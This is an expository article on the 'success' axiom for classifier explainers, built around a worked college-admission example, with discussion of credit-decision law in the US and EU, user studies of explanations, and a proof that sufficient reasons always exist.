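# The success property for explainers: when an explanation must exist and when it may not

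## Explainers, explanations and the success property

In explainable artificial intelligence, an explainer is a function that takes a question about a classifier, such as why a college's admission software rejected an applicant, and returns a set of explanations. This definition allows the set to be empty. An explainer has the success property if it returns at least one explanation for every question.

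*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) lists ten axioms for explainers, the first of which is success. An axiom here is a property that one might want an explainer to have, stated precisely enough to prove which explainers have it and which combinations of properties no explainer can have. Some of these impossible combinations include success, which is why such a simple requirement has been studied.

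The question of whether an explanation exists arises particularly for feature selection. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes feature attribution, which gives every feature a number for its importance, from feature selection, which identifies a set of features that determines the decision. An attribution tool such as SHAP computes its numbers from a fixed formula, so it always produces a result, even when the numbers are misleading. A selection method searches for a set that meets a definition, and sometimes no such set exists.

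### The college admission classifier

A small example from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. A college decides on applicants from four yes-or-no features. E is 1 if the applicant passed the entrance exam, F is 1 for a first-time applicant, W is 1 for someone with work experience, and GPA is 1 for good grades. The classifier admits applicants who passed the exam and who also have at least one of three further things: an earlier application (F=0), work experience or good grades. In logical notation,

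Admit = E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ GPA),

and the classifier denies everyone else. Darwiche and Hirth obtained the formula by compiling a Bayesian network, a kind of probabilistic model, into a decision diagram that gives the same output on every input. They also use a version with a fifth feature, whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown, to study bias, and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) takes up that longer version.

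A feature together with one of its values, such as E=1, is a literal. An instance is a complete description of one case, with one value for every feature, so four binary features give 2⁴ = 16 instances. Eight of them have E=1, and of those eight only the first-time applicant with neither work experience nor good grades fails to get in. The classifier therefore admits 7 instances and denies 9. Here are four of the sixteen:

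| Applicant | E | F | W | GPA | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Deny |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Deny |
| Susan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Admit |
| Greg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Admit |

The examples of Susan and Greg come from Darwiche and Hirth. A and B differ only in the exam, which B passed and A did not. If A had passed, the classifier would still reject A, just as it rejects B. B and Susan differ only in their grades, so B is one change away from admission and A is two.

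Amgoud and Ben-Naim write the same classifier as five if-then rules, but a rule can include conditions that the outcome doesn't depend on. One rule admits an applicant with E=1, F=1 and W=1, although F=1 is unnecessary because someone with the exam and work experience gets in whether or not it is a first application. Darwiche and Hirth list the shortest conditions that force each outcome. For admission these are {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} and {E=1, GPA=1}; for denial they are {E=0} and {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}. Amgoud and Ben-Naim remark that the minimal reasons correspond to the preconditions of their rules, but only the number matches, not the contents.

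### What an explainer is asked, and what it returns

An explanation here is a set of literals in which no feature appears twice. In the admission example, each of the four features can appear with the value 0, appear with the value 1, or be absent, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible explanations. These range from the empty set to the 16 full instances. An explainer answers a question by choosing any number of these 81 sets, possibly none.

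A class question asks why a classifier assigns a class in general, such as why this college denies people. An instance question asks why a single instance got its class, such as why the college denied B. Amgoud and Ben-Naim wrote their axioms for class questions. A year later, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) carried several of them over to instance questions in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*.

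Three kinds of explanation matter for instance questions. A sufficient reason explains why the instance got its class. It is a part of the instance that guarantees the class whatever the other features are. A necessary reason explains what the decision depended on. It is a part of the instance whose absence would change the class. A counterfactual explains why the instance did not get a different class. It is a set of new feature values that change the class when put into the instance. For B, {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} is a sufficient reason for denial, {GPA=0} is a necessary reason, and {GPA=1} is a counterfactual. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any literal from it loses the guarantee.

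The terms vary from paper to paper, which causes confusion. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation. They pair it with the contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features whose values someone could change to alter the prediction, and note that others call this a necessary reason. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) keeps the same pair and words the questions as why the instance got class c and why it did not get a different one. Darwiche and Hirth use "necessary reason" only where a decision has a single sufficient reason. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use "sufficient reason" for some counterfactuals, because the new values suffice to bring about a different decision. Their example is Alice,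 who earns $20K and would have been eligible for a loan at $35K. In the older sense, a sufficient reason for Alice's refusal would have to come from her actual situation, which does not include an income of $35K.

Amgoud and Cooper's Feasibility axiom requires every explanation to be part of the instance it explains, written E ⊆ x (E here is any explanation and x the instance). Amgoud and Ben-Naim's version, for class questions, requires every reason to be part of at least one instance of the class. The name is misleading because neither version concerns whether a person could feasibly change something, and "containment" would describe the axiom better. For applicant A, the set {E=0} satisfies the axiom because A failed the exam. The set {E=1, W=1} violates it because A has neither a pass nor work experience, even though A might go on to pass the exam and find a job. Amgoud and Cooper discuss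 whether a person can make a change under a separate heading, actionability, and observe that an explainer that requires it may no longer satisfy success. Cooper and Amgoud also use "feasible" in another sense, calling an instance feasible if its combination of values can occur at all.

### Success, stated exactly

Write L for the explainer and L(Q) for the set of explanations it returns on question Q. A class question consists of a theory (the features, their possible values and the list of classes), a classifier κ and a class c. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's axiom then reads:

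L(Q) ≠ ∅ for every class question Q.

For individual decisions, Cooper and Amgoud hold the theory and the classifier fixed and let the instance vary:

L(x) ≠ ∅ for every instance x that satisfies the constraints.

The constraints exclude combinations of feature values that cannot occur. Their example has features for gender and pregnancy and the constraint that only women can be pregnant, so no explanation is required for how the classifier would treat an instance that violates it. Amgoud and Cooper's later version combines the theory, the classifier and the instance into one query and requires a non-empty answer to every query.

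These definitions require an explanation in every case. An explainer that produces explanations for the college's admissions but none for its denials lacks success, even if it explains every other classifier's decisions perfectly. Success is a worst-case property, so one unanswerable question is enough to prove that an explainer lacks it. The proof doesn't show how often such questions arise in practice.

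Success differs from most of the other axioms, which constrain only the explanations an explainer returns, so an explainer that returns nothing satisfies them trivially. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) lists ten axioms for explainers that work from a sample of instances. An explainer that returns the empty set for every question satisfies seven of them, including validity, which requires that no instance in the sample contradict an explanation. It fails only success and two completeness axioms, which forbid leaving out valid explanations.

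At the other extreme, Amgoud and colleagues describe an explainer that returns the whole instance as the explanation. For the college's denial of B, the explanation is that B passed the exam, is a first-time applicant, has no work experience and does not have good grades. This explainer satisfies success and five of the other nine axioms, but its inventors call it useless to the people who receive its explanations. Success is therefore easy to achieve on its own. It becomes hard to achieve when there are also requirements on what the explanations contain, or on how explanations for different classes fit together, which is called coherence.

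### No explanation and the empty explanation

If L(Q) = ∅, the explainer has returned no explanation, whereas if L(Q) = {∅}, it has returned one explanation that contains no literals. A programmer would write the first as `[]`, an empty list, and the second as `[[]]`, a list whose only entry is an empty list.

Success forbids the answer ∅. A separate axiom, non-triviality, forbids the empty explanation:

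∅ ∉ L(Q) for every question Q.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim call this axiom Explainability, and the later papers call it Non-Triviality. All give the same argument for it, that an explanation without literals gives no information. Neither success nor non-triviality implies the other. An explainer that returns ∅ violates success but satisfies non-triviality, because it returns no explanation that could be empty. An explainer that returns {∅} satisfies success but violates non-triviality.

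Both failures occur on the admission classifier, for class questions about necessary reasons. A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class has it. E=1 is core to Admit, because all seven admitted instances have it. Deny has no core literal, because B passed the exam and A did not, and the eight instances with E=0 cover every combination of the other three features. Amgoud and Ben-Naim count a set of literals as necessary for a class if no instance that lacks any of those literals belongs to the class. Such a set can contain only core literals, which leaves {E=1} and the empty set for Admit, and only the empty set for Deny. The empty set qualifies trivially, because no instance lacks it.

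Amgoud and Ben-Naim define one explainer that returns every necessary set, and another that returns only the smallest non-empty ones. On the two class questions they give:

| Class question | All necessary sets | Smallest non-empty ones |
|---|---|---|
| Why Admit? | {∅, {E=1}} | {{E=1}} |
| Why Deny? | {∅} | ∅ |

The explainer in the middle column has success but lacks non-triviality. It violates non-triviality even on Admit, where it returns ∅ alongside a good reason. The explainer in the right-hand column has non-triviality but lacks success because of Deny. A denied applicant learns nothing from either {∅} or ∅. Whether the explainer counts as successful depends on whether its definition allows the empty set as an explanation, so a claim that an explainer "always returns an explanation" is of little use until one knows whether it also has non-triviality.

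### At least two classes in use

Most of this work depends on an easily overlooked assumption about the classifier. Amgoud and Ben-Naim require the theory to list at least two classes and the classifier to be surjective, meaning that it assigns every class to at least one instance. So for any class, some instance has it and some instance does not, because another class must also have an instance and no instance gets two classes. Amgoud and Cooper assume the same, and so do Ignatiev and colleagues. Létoffé and colleagues and *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) require slightly less, only that the classifier not be constant, meaning that at least two instances get different outputs.

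To see what the assumption does, imagine a college that denies everyone, including B. Nothing about B is needed to guarantee the denial, so the only minimal sufficient reason is the empty set, and an explainer that returns minimal sufficient reasons outputs {∅}. This satisfies success because the output contains an explanation, but it violates non-triviality because that explanation is empty. Darwiche and Hirth allow for this case in their proof that every decision has a sufficient reason, where they mention "the empty term". An explainer that returns counterfactuals must output ∅, which violates success, because no change to B's values would get B admitted.

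Both problems disappear when the classifier predicts at least two classes. If the college admits at least one instance, the empty set no longer guarantees denial, because the admitted instance also contains the empty set. There is also now an instance of another class that a counterfactual can use. Létoffé and colleagues point out that the empty set cannot be a contrastive explanation for any classifier, constant or not, because the prediction cannot change if every feature keeps its value.

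The stronger assumption, surjectivity, matters for class questions. Suppose the college's list of outcomes also contains a waiting list on which the classifier never puts anyone. The classifier is not constant, since it admits some instances and denies others. But no set of literals guarantees a place on the waiting list, so an explainer that looks for sufficient reasons returns ∅ when someone asks why the classifier assigns that class. Surjectivity rules out this case because it requires the classifier to assign every class to at least one instance.

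Even if a classifier is surjective on the full set of instances, it may assign only one class to the instances that the constraints allow. If the college has not yet held its entrance exam, nobody can have E=1, and eight of the sixteen instances remain. The admission formula denies all eight, although it admits 7 of the full 16. Cooper and Amgoud report non-triviality for all eleven types of explanation they compare, but for the types that use every possible instance, this requires at least two classes among the instances that the constraints allow. They do not say that their classifier is surjective, except that for explanations drawn from a sample they assume every class occurs in the sample.

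## Why people ask for an explanation in every case

Amgoud and Ben-Naim defend success in a single sentence. They write that people need explanations, and give the example of a customer whose loan application a bank has refused. The example doesn't quite fit their axiom, because the customer asks an instance question and the axiom covers class questions. An explainer can answer the class question and still have no explanation to give the customer.

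The college shows how. Suppose an explainer returns only {E=0} when someone asks why the college denies people. The answer is true, since nobody gets in without the exam, and it isn't empty, so it is enough for success on this question. But applicant B passed the exam. To cover B, the explainer must also return {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}. Amgoud and Ben-Naim have a separate axiom for this, representativity, which requires every instance of a class to contain at least one of the reasons returned for that class:

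for every instance x with κ(x) = c, some R ∈ L(Q) satisfies R ⊆ x.

Representativity implies success, because the classifier assigns every class to at least one instance, and representativity requires that instance to contain one of the reasons for its class. Success does not imply representativity, since the explainer that returns only {E=0} satisfies the first but not the second. To be sure of getting a reason that applies to them, a refused customer therefore needs either success for instance questions or representativity for class questions.

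An auditor, such as a regulator or the college's own compliance officer, wants to know every way an applicant can be denied, and whether any of them depends on something the college should not use. If the explainer returns nothing for Deny, she can't start auditing that class. If it returns only {E=0}, she may conclude that the exam explains every denial and never check how the college treats first-time applicants.

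The same incomplete explainer covers eight of the nine denied instances. It leaves out B, who is one change away from admission and has more reason than most to question the result. Gaps need not fall on such cases, but the organisation that runs an explainer has an interest in where they fall. If it may leave some decisions unexplained, it can choose the ones whose explanations would be embarrassing. Requiring an explanation in every case removes that choice.

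### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes one purpose of the Act's notices as making credit decisions transparent to applicants. Under section 1002.9 of the regulation, reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. If she does, the lender has 30 days to reply.

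This legal duty is narrower than success in that it covers only refusals and other adverse actions. A lender that approves an application can send the credit card without an explanation. An explainer that explained every refusal but no approval could therefore meet the legal duty and still lack success.

The regulation also bars a lender from saying only that the decision followed its internal standards or policies, or only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Either statement can be true, but the applicant learns nothing from it about her own case, so this rule has much the same effect as non-triviality. A lender also may not give an incomplete application as its reason if it had enough information to decide.

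The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. So a lender can name features without giving their values, which is less than a set of literals. The factors it names don't have to guarantee the refusal, as a sufficient reason would, and the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome.

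Some lenders automatically refuse applicants on a single ground, such as a past bankruptcy or being a minor. The lender must then disclose that ground, which is a sufficient reason in the strict sense, even though the applicant can't undo a bankruptcy or change her age.

The commentary accepts two methods for picking reasons out of a credit score, and they differ on success. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first method takes the average over applicants who just passed, the second over all applicants. Suppose the score is a sum of points and the lender refuses anyone below a pass mark t. Write sᵢ for the applicant's points on factor i and mᵢ for the average points of those who just passed. Then

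Σ sᵢ < t ≤ Σ mᵢ, so Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ) < 0,

and at least one of the differences must be negative. The first method therefore always finds a factor to name, provided that somebody has just passed. The second has no such guarantee, as an invented example with a pass mark of 100 makes clear:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Average of those who just passed | 55 | 50 | 105 |
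| Average of all applicants | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The applicant scores 10 points lower on the first factor and 5 points lower on the second than those who just passed. She is above the average for all applicants on both factors, so the second method yields no reason. The lender must still give her one and would have to find it another way.

Lenders often buy a credit score from another company, and a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose the main factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score but not what the lender did with it, and according to the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the lender's duty under Regulation B.

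In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. According to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*, lenders had to give specific reasons even when a black-box model made those reasons hard to identify, and the bureau's director said there was no special exemption for artificial intelligence. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The circulars interpreted the regulation but did not create the duty, so lenders with black-box models still have to give specific reasons, with less official guidance on how to do so.

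The regulation changed in 2026, but apparently not in what it requires of refusal notices, since the bureau's own summary, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to them. A rule of April 22 removed liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but fall harder on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), and a lawsuit against it was still under way in late August, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). A second rule, of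 May 1, removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so auditors and anyone else looking for patterns in those refusals will have less data.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human involved, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explanation of the individual decision appears explicitly only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not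 binding by itself.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of what Article 15 means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract of €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, which makes the refusal harder to understand. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency should have given her meaningful information or, at the very least, proper reasons why it could not.

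The Austrian court that had to enforce the decision appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to hand over CK's data, the formula behind the score, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The CJEU instead ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An algorithm on its own does not meet that standard. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data protection law, reads the ruling as also rejecting a detailed account of every computational step.

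The court mentioned counterfactuals only as an option. According to the press release, it "could" be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The court did not require a sufficient reason either. A company might comply with a counterfactual, a sufficient reason, or a plain description that is neither, as long as the person can understand the decision and challenge it. A trade secret no longer justifies giving no explanation, because the company must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

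Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right against organisations that use certain high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or decide college admissions. Someone harmed by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. That is a request for reasons, and the article does not mention counterfactuals. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so there is some doubt about how far anyone can rely on it before then.

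### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

None of these laws requires a counterfactual in every case, yet much of the research on explaining decisions to the people they affect has concentrated on counterfactuals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made an influential argument for them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A company can tell an applicant, without revealing how its model works, that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter and her colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help the person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what would have to change for a better result in future.

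Only the third aim needs a change that the person could make. Suppose a college applicant is rejected by the version of the classifier with a feature for a rich hometown, and would have got in if that feature alone had been different. She can't change where she comes from, but she now understands that her hometown counted against her, which gives her a better ground for complaint than any advice about grades could. Wachter and her co-authors likewise point out that if changing a person's race changes the outcome, the decision depends on race. They add that a few counterfactuals that leave race unchanged don't prove that it played no part.

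Contesting a decision can also mean correcting the record. Suppose the college wrongly enters Susan's grades as GPA=0. Her record is now identical to B's, and the classifier denies her. She learns from the counterfactual {GPA=1} which entry to check, and she can send in her transcript without changing anything about herself. B gets the same counterfactual, but his grades really are poor. It helps him get in only if he can still improve them, which he can't if he has already left school. For some people, no feasible change leads to a different decision, so an explainer that considers only feasible changes can't return a counterfactual for them.

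The strength of the case for success therefore depends on the aim. For the first two aims, understanding and challenge, an explainer may use any change to the data, even one the person could never make. The CJEU's wording fits this, because the court referred to variation in the data and had those two aims in mind. In its 2023 announcement, the CFPB also claimed that explanations improve people's future chances of credit, which is the third aim, although Regulation B doesn't require a lender to tell applicants what they could do differently.

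### What user studies have found

People affected by a decision often prefer to hear how they could get a better outcome, according to work by the psychologist Ruth Byrne that Amgoud and Cooper cite. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit. Some saw counterfactuals, some saw causal ("because") explanations, and a control group saw descriptions that explained nothing. People who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations, though they reported more satisfaction and trust.

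This kind of causal explanation is close to a sufficient reason, but it names a factor without guaranteeing that the factor determines the outcome whatever the other features are. With that caveat, the result gives little reason to insist on counterfactuals when the aim is understanding. It also means that asking people how satisfied they are is a poor way to find out what they have understood.

Explanations with no content can have an effect too. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people at a photocopier and asked to go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when told that the person was in a rush. When the only reason given was that the person had to make copies, 93% agreed. When the request was for twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard this empty reason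 or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

Psychologists call an explanation of this kind placebic, because it has the form of an explanation but contains no information. Eiband, Buschek, Kremer and colleagues (2019) tested placebic explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanation, one got a placebic explanation and one got a real explanation. The placebic and real explanation groups had similar levels of trust. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Advice about food also matters less than a loan, and the photocopier results suggest that people pay more attention when more is at stake.

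Even so, these findings are a reason to be wary of success on its own. If users can't reliably tell an empty explanation from a real one, their satisfaction won't reveal that an explainer is giving empty ones, and the ban on answers such as "you did not reach the qualifying score" protects people who might otherwise accept them. Both the drink-drive study and the food study included people who got no explanation, but neither tested the situation success is meant to prevent, where a person asks why, learns that the explainer has no answer for her, and knows that it has answered other people.

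### The risk of plausible but wrong answers

When people must give an answer in every case, the easiest way to comply is to say something that sounds right. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), for example, a bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score, a stable job and sufficient income, because it could not be sure that the income would continue. The bank asked whether to put "insufficient income" on the notice. Most applicants would have found that believable, but the journal answered that it would be inaccurate under Regulation B because the income was sufficient. It suggested wording about the continuation or stability of income instead.

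Software can make the same mistake, particularly when it works from a sample. Amgoud and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, and a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when they differ. The sample contains only the instances (0,0), with class 0, and (0,1), with class 1. An explainer can give {f₂=0} as the reason (0,0) got class 0, because the only other instance in the sample has f₂=1. This explanation is short and fits the whole sample, but it is wrong because (1,0) also has f₂=0 and gets class 1.

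The usual reply is that nobody should ask for success without validity, which bans explanations that the sample contradicts. An explainer can satisfy both, because it can always fall back on the whole instance, which is never false. Amgoud and colleagues prove that five maximal combinations of the axioms they consider include both containment and validity, and that four of these also include success. Regulation B similarly has one rule that the lender must give reasons and another that the reasons must be the real ones.

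The reply is logically sound but leaves a practical difficulty. Validity in these theorems is relative to the sample, so {f₂=0} counts as valid even though it is wrong. An explainer can avoid this by checking against every possible instance, but that check is co-NP-complete, so for classifiers in general the time that known methods need can grow exponentially with the number of features. Checking against a sample takes time proportional to the number of instances times the number of features. A lender with a large model may therefore be able to guarantee every applicant an answer that fits its data without being able to establish that the answer is true of the model.

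## Why a sufficient reason always exists

Every decision of every classifier has at least one sufficient reason. The proof starts from the whole instance and removes whatever isn't needed to guarantee the decision.

When a classifier puts an instance x in class c, the full set of x's literals guarantees c, because x is the only instance that contains them all. That set is therefore a sufficient reason. Cooper and Amgoud describe a deletion procedure that reduces it to a minimal one by going through the literals in turn and dropping each one if the rest still guarantee c. The procedure tests each feature's literal once, so it stops after finitely many steps, and the set guarantees c at every step.

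The result is also minimal. Suppose the procedure tested a literal l when the current set was S, and kept it. Then some instance y of another class contains everything in S except l. Later deletions can only shrink the set, so the final set M satisfies

M ∖ {l} ⊆ S ∖ {l} ⊆ y.

The same instance y shows that dropping l from M would lose the guarantee. A literal that survives its test therefore never needs to be tested again, so a single pass is enough.

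The argument assumes only that the classifier has finitely many features and gives each instance exactly one class. It therefore applies to both the college's formula and a neural network, although each test can take a very long time for a large network. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports "success rates" for explanations of tree models, but these measure how often a program finished before a time limit, not whether an explanation existed.

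### The order of deletion

Applicant A failed the exam, is a first-time applicant, and has neither work experience nor good grades. If the procedure tests the exam first, it runs as follows:

| Literal tested | What is left without it | Does that guarantee denial? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| E=0 | {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} | Yes, only A and B fit it, and the college denies both | Drop |
| F=1 | {W=0, GPA=0} | No, an earlier applicant who passed the exam gets in | Keep |
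| W=0 | {F=1, GPA=0} | No, someone with the exam and work experience gets in | Keep |
| GPA=0 | {F=1, W=0} | No, Susan gets in | Keep |

The reason for A's denial is then {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}. If the procedure tests the exam last, it drops the other three literals, since failing the exam is enough for a denial, and ends with {E=0}. Of the 24 possible orders of the four literals, the six that begin with the exam lead to the longer reason and the other eighteen lead to {E=0}.

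Both answers are correct and minimal, but they would give A different ideas about what to do next. If the college gives only {E=0}, A may study for the exam, pass it, and get the same rejection as B. Success requires only one explanation, so an explainer that always stops at the first reason it finds satisfies it. With such an explainer, whoever sets the order decides which reason each applicant hears. Every order gives B the same reason, {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}.

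{E=0} is also the smaller of A's two reasons. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) distinguishes a minimal reason, which is no longer sufficient if any literal is removed, from a minimum-size reason, which has the fewest literals of all the minimal reasons. A minimum-size reason is generally harder to find because it requires a search among all the minimal ones.

### From one applicant to a whole class

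For a class question, an explainer can collect the minimal reasons of every instance in the class. Each instance then contains at least one of the collected reasons, so the explainer satisfies representativity and therefore success. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call this the min-abductive explainer. It satisfies all ten of their axioms except Coreness, which allows only core literals in an explanation.

The minimal reasons for Admit can be derived by hand. A set that guarantees admission must contain E=1, since otherwise it also fits someone who failed the exam. It must also contain F=0, W=1 or GPA=1, since otherwise it fits B. Any one of those three literals is enough alongside E=1, so there are exactly three minimal reasons. In the if-then version of the classifier, two of the three rules for admission also contain F=1, which deletion would remove. Being a first-time applicant can only hurt in this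 classifier, but an applicant who read those rules as reasons might think it had helped her.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim also state a theorem that singles out the min-abductive explainer. According to the theorem, it is the only explainer that satisfies four axioms together:

- Irreducibility: if any literal is dropped from a reason, what remains also fits an instance of another class.
- Containment: every reason is part of some instance of its class.
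- Representativity: every instance of the class contains a reason for it.
- Coherence: no instance can contain reasons for two different classes.

Most of the proof is short. Suppose an explainer satisfies the four axioms and has a reason R for class c that is also contained in an instance y of another class. By representativity, y also contains a reason R′ for its own class. This contradicts coherence, which doesn't allow y to contain both R and R′. Every reason therefore guarantees its class, and irreducibility makes it minimal.

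But the axioms do not require the explainer to return every minimal reason, so the word "only" is too strong. Suppose a lender checks a domestic credit record for citizens (a=1) and a foreign one for everyone else (a=0), and approves applicants whose checked record is good (b=1 for domestic, c=1 for foreign). Approval has three minimal reasons: {a=1, b=1}, {a=0, c=1} and {b=1, c=1}. The first two cover everyone the lender approves, so an explainer that omits {b=1, c=1} still satisfies all four axioms. However, an applicant with two good records could learn only from the omitted reason that she would get the loan whatever her citizenship.

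The four axioms guarantee a set of minimal reasons that covers the class, but this set may not include every minimal reason. For the college's classifier it includes them all, because each reason covers an applicant whom no other reason covers. Susan, for example, is covered by {E=1, GPA=1} but by neither of the other two reasons for admission.

### When nothing changes the decision

Deletion ends in the empty set when a college denies everyone, and the same can happen with real neural networks. Researchers who explain image classifiers often require a guarantee only for images close to the original, in which each pixel may change by a small amount. If no such change alters the class, the only minimal reason is the empty set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes minimal reasons of this local kind and averages its results only over images whose class such a change can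 alter.

An empty reason for a robust image is useful because it shows that no small change to the pixels could have altered the network's decision. The usual objection to empty explanations, that they give no information, is therefore weaker here. However, an empty reason still doesn't show what the network responded to in the image.

### When some combinations cannot occur

A reason normally has to guarantee the class for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) requires the guarantee only over instances that satisfy the constraints. The existence proof still works unchanged if the instance being explained satisfies them too. Its full set of feature values still guarantees its class, and deleting unnecessary values still ends in a minimal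 set.

Constraints can make reasons shorter but never require longer ones. An ordinary reason guarantees the class for all instances, including those the constraints allow, so deletion can start from that reason and may remove more from it. Gorji and Rubin give the example of a company that shortlists graduates by the courses they took. For one student, the ordinary reason is that she took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. Since the university makes Probability a prerequisite for Artificial Intelligence, the reason can leave Probability out.

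Gorji and Rubin also tested the idea on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, trained on data from 6,945 patients. For one patient with a favourable prediction, the branch of the tree had five conditions and the ordinary minimal reason had four. Two of those four excluded particular age bands. Given that a patient belongs to exactly one age band, the explainer could replace those two conditions with the patient's own band, which left three. The longer reason was still valid and applied to more patients, so Gorji and Rubin returned both.

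How an explainer treats impossible instances greatly affects the reasons it gives. Gorji and Rubin let these instances count as either class, whichever helps the guarantee. Treating them as negative cases, which might seem more natural, produced a reason for the same patient that listed, for each categorical variable, the value the patient had and every value the patient did not have.

One drawback of shorter reasons is that they can name features that don't affect the output. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 exactly when f₁=0, under the constraint that f₁=1 and f₂=0 never occur together. Any instance with f₂=0 must then have f₁=0, so {f₂=0} is a minimal reason for class 1 even though f₂ has no effect on the output. They call such a reason superfluous. A lender that gave a refused applicant such a reason would be naming a factor its model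 never used, contrary to the official commentary on Regulation B.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, which can be pictured as a vote. Three people vote on a proposal, and the majority wins. The first two vote yes, the third votes no, and the proposal passes. Suppose the third person votes no only when both of the others vote yes. Her no vote then guarantees that the proposal passes, so it counts as a sufficient reason for that result even though she voted against it.

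Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to keep a reason only if no other reason covers all the same possible instances and more. In their gender and pregnancy example, the classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. A pregnant woman has two minimal reasons, {female} and {pregnant}. Since {female} covers all women and {pregnant} only some of them, the explainer keeps {female}. In the vote, the third person's no covers one possible outcome, and a yes from either of the others covers that outcome and two more, so the explainer discards the no.

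This filter always leaves an instance with at least one reason. The explainer discards a reason only when another reason covers strictly more instances, and with finitely many instances that can't go on forever. The filter can also remove many reasons. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier whose output equals its last feature, under the constraint that the last feature is 1 exactly when the number of other features equal to 1 is at least half the total number of features. With 20 features, an instance in which every feature is 1 has 92,378 minimal reasons of ten literals each, plus the single-literal reason that the last feature is 1, which is the only one the filter keeps.

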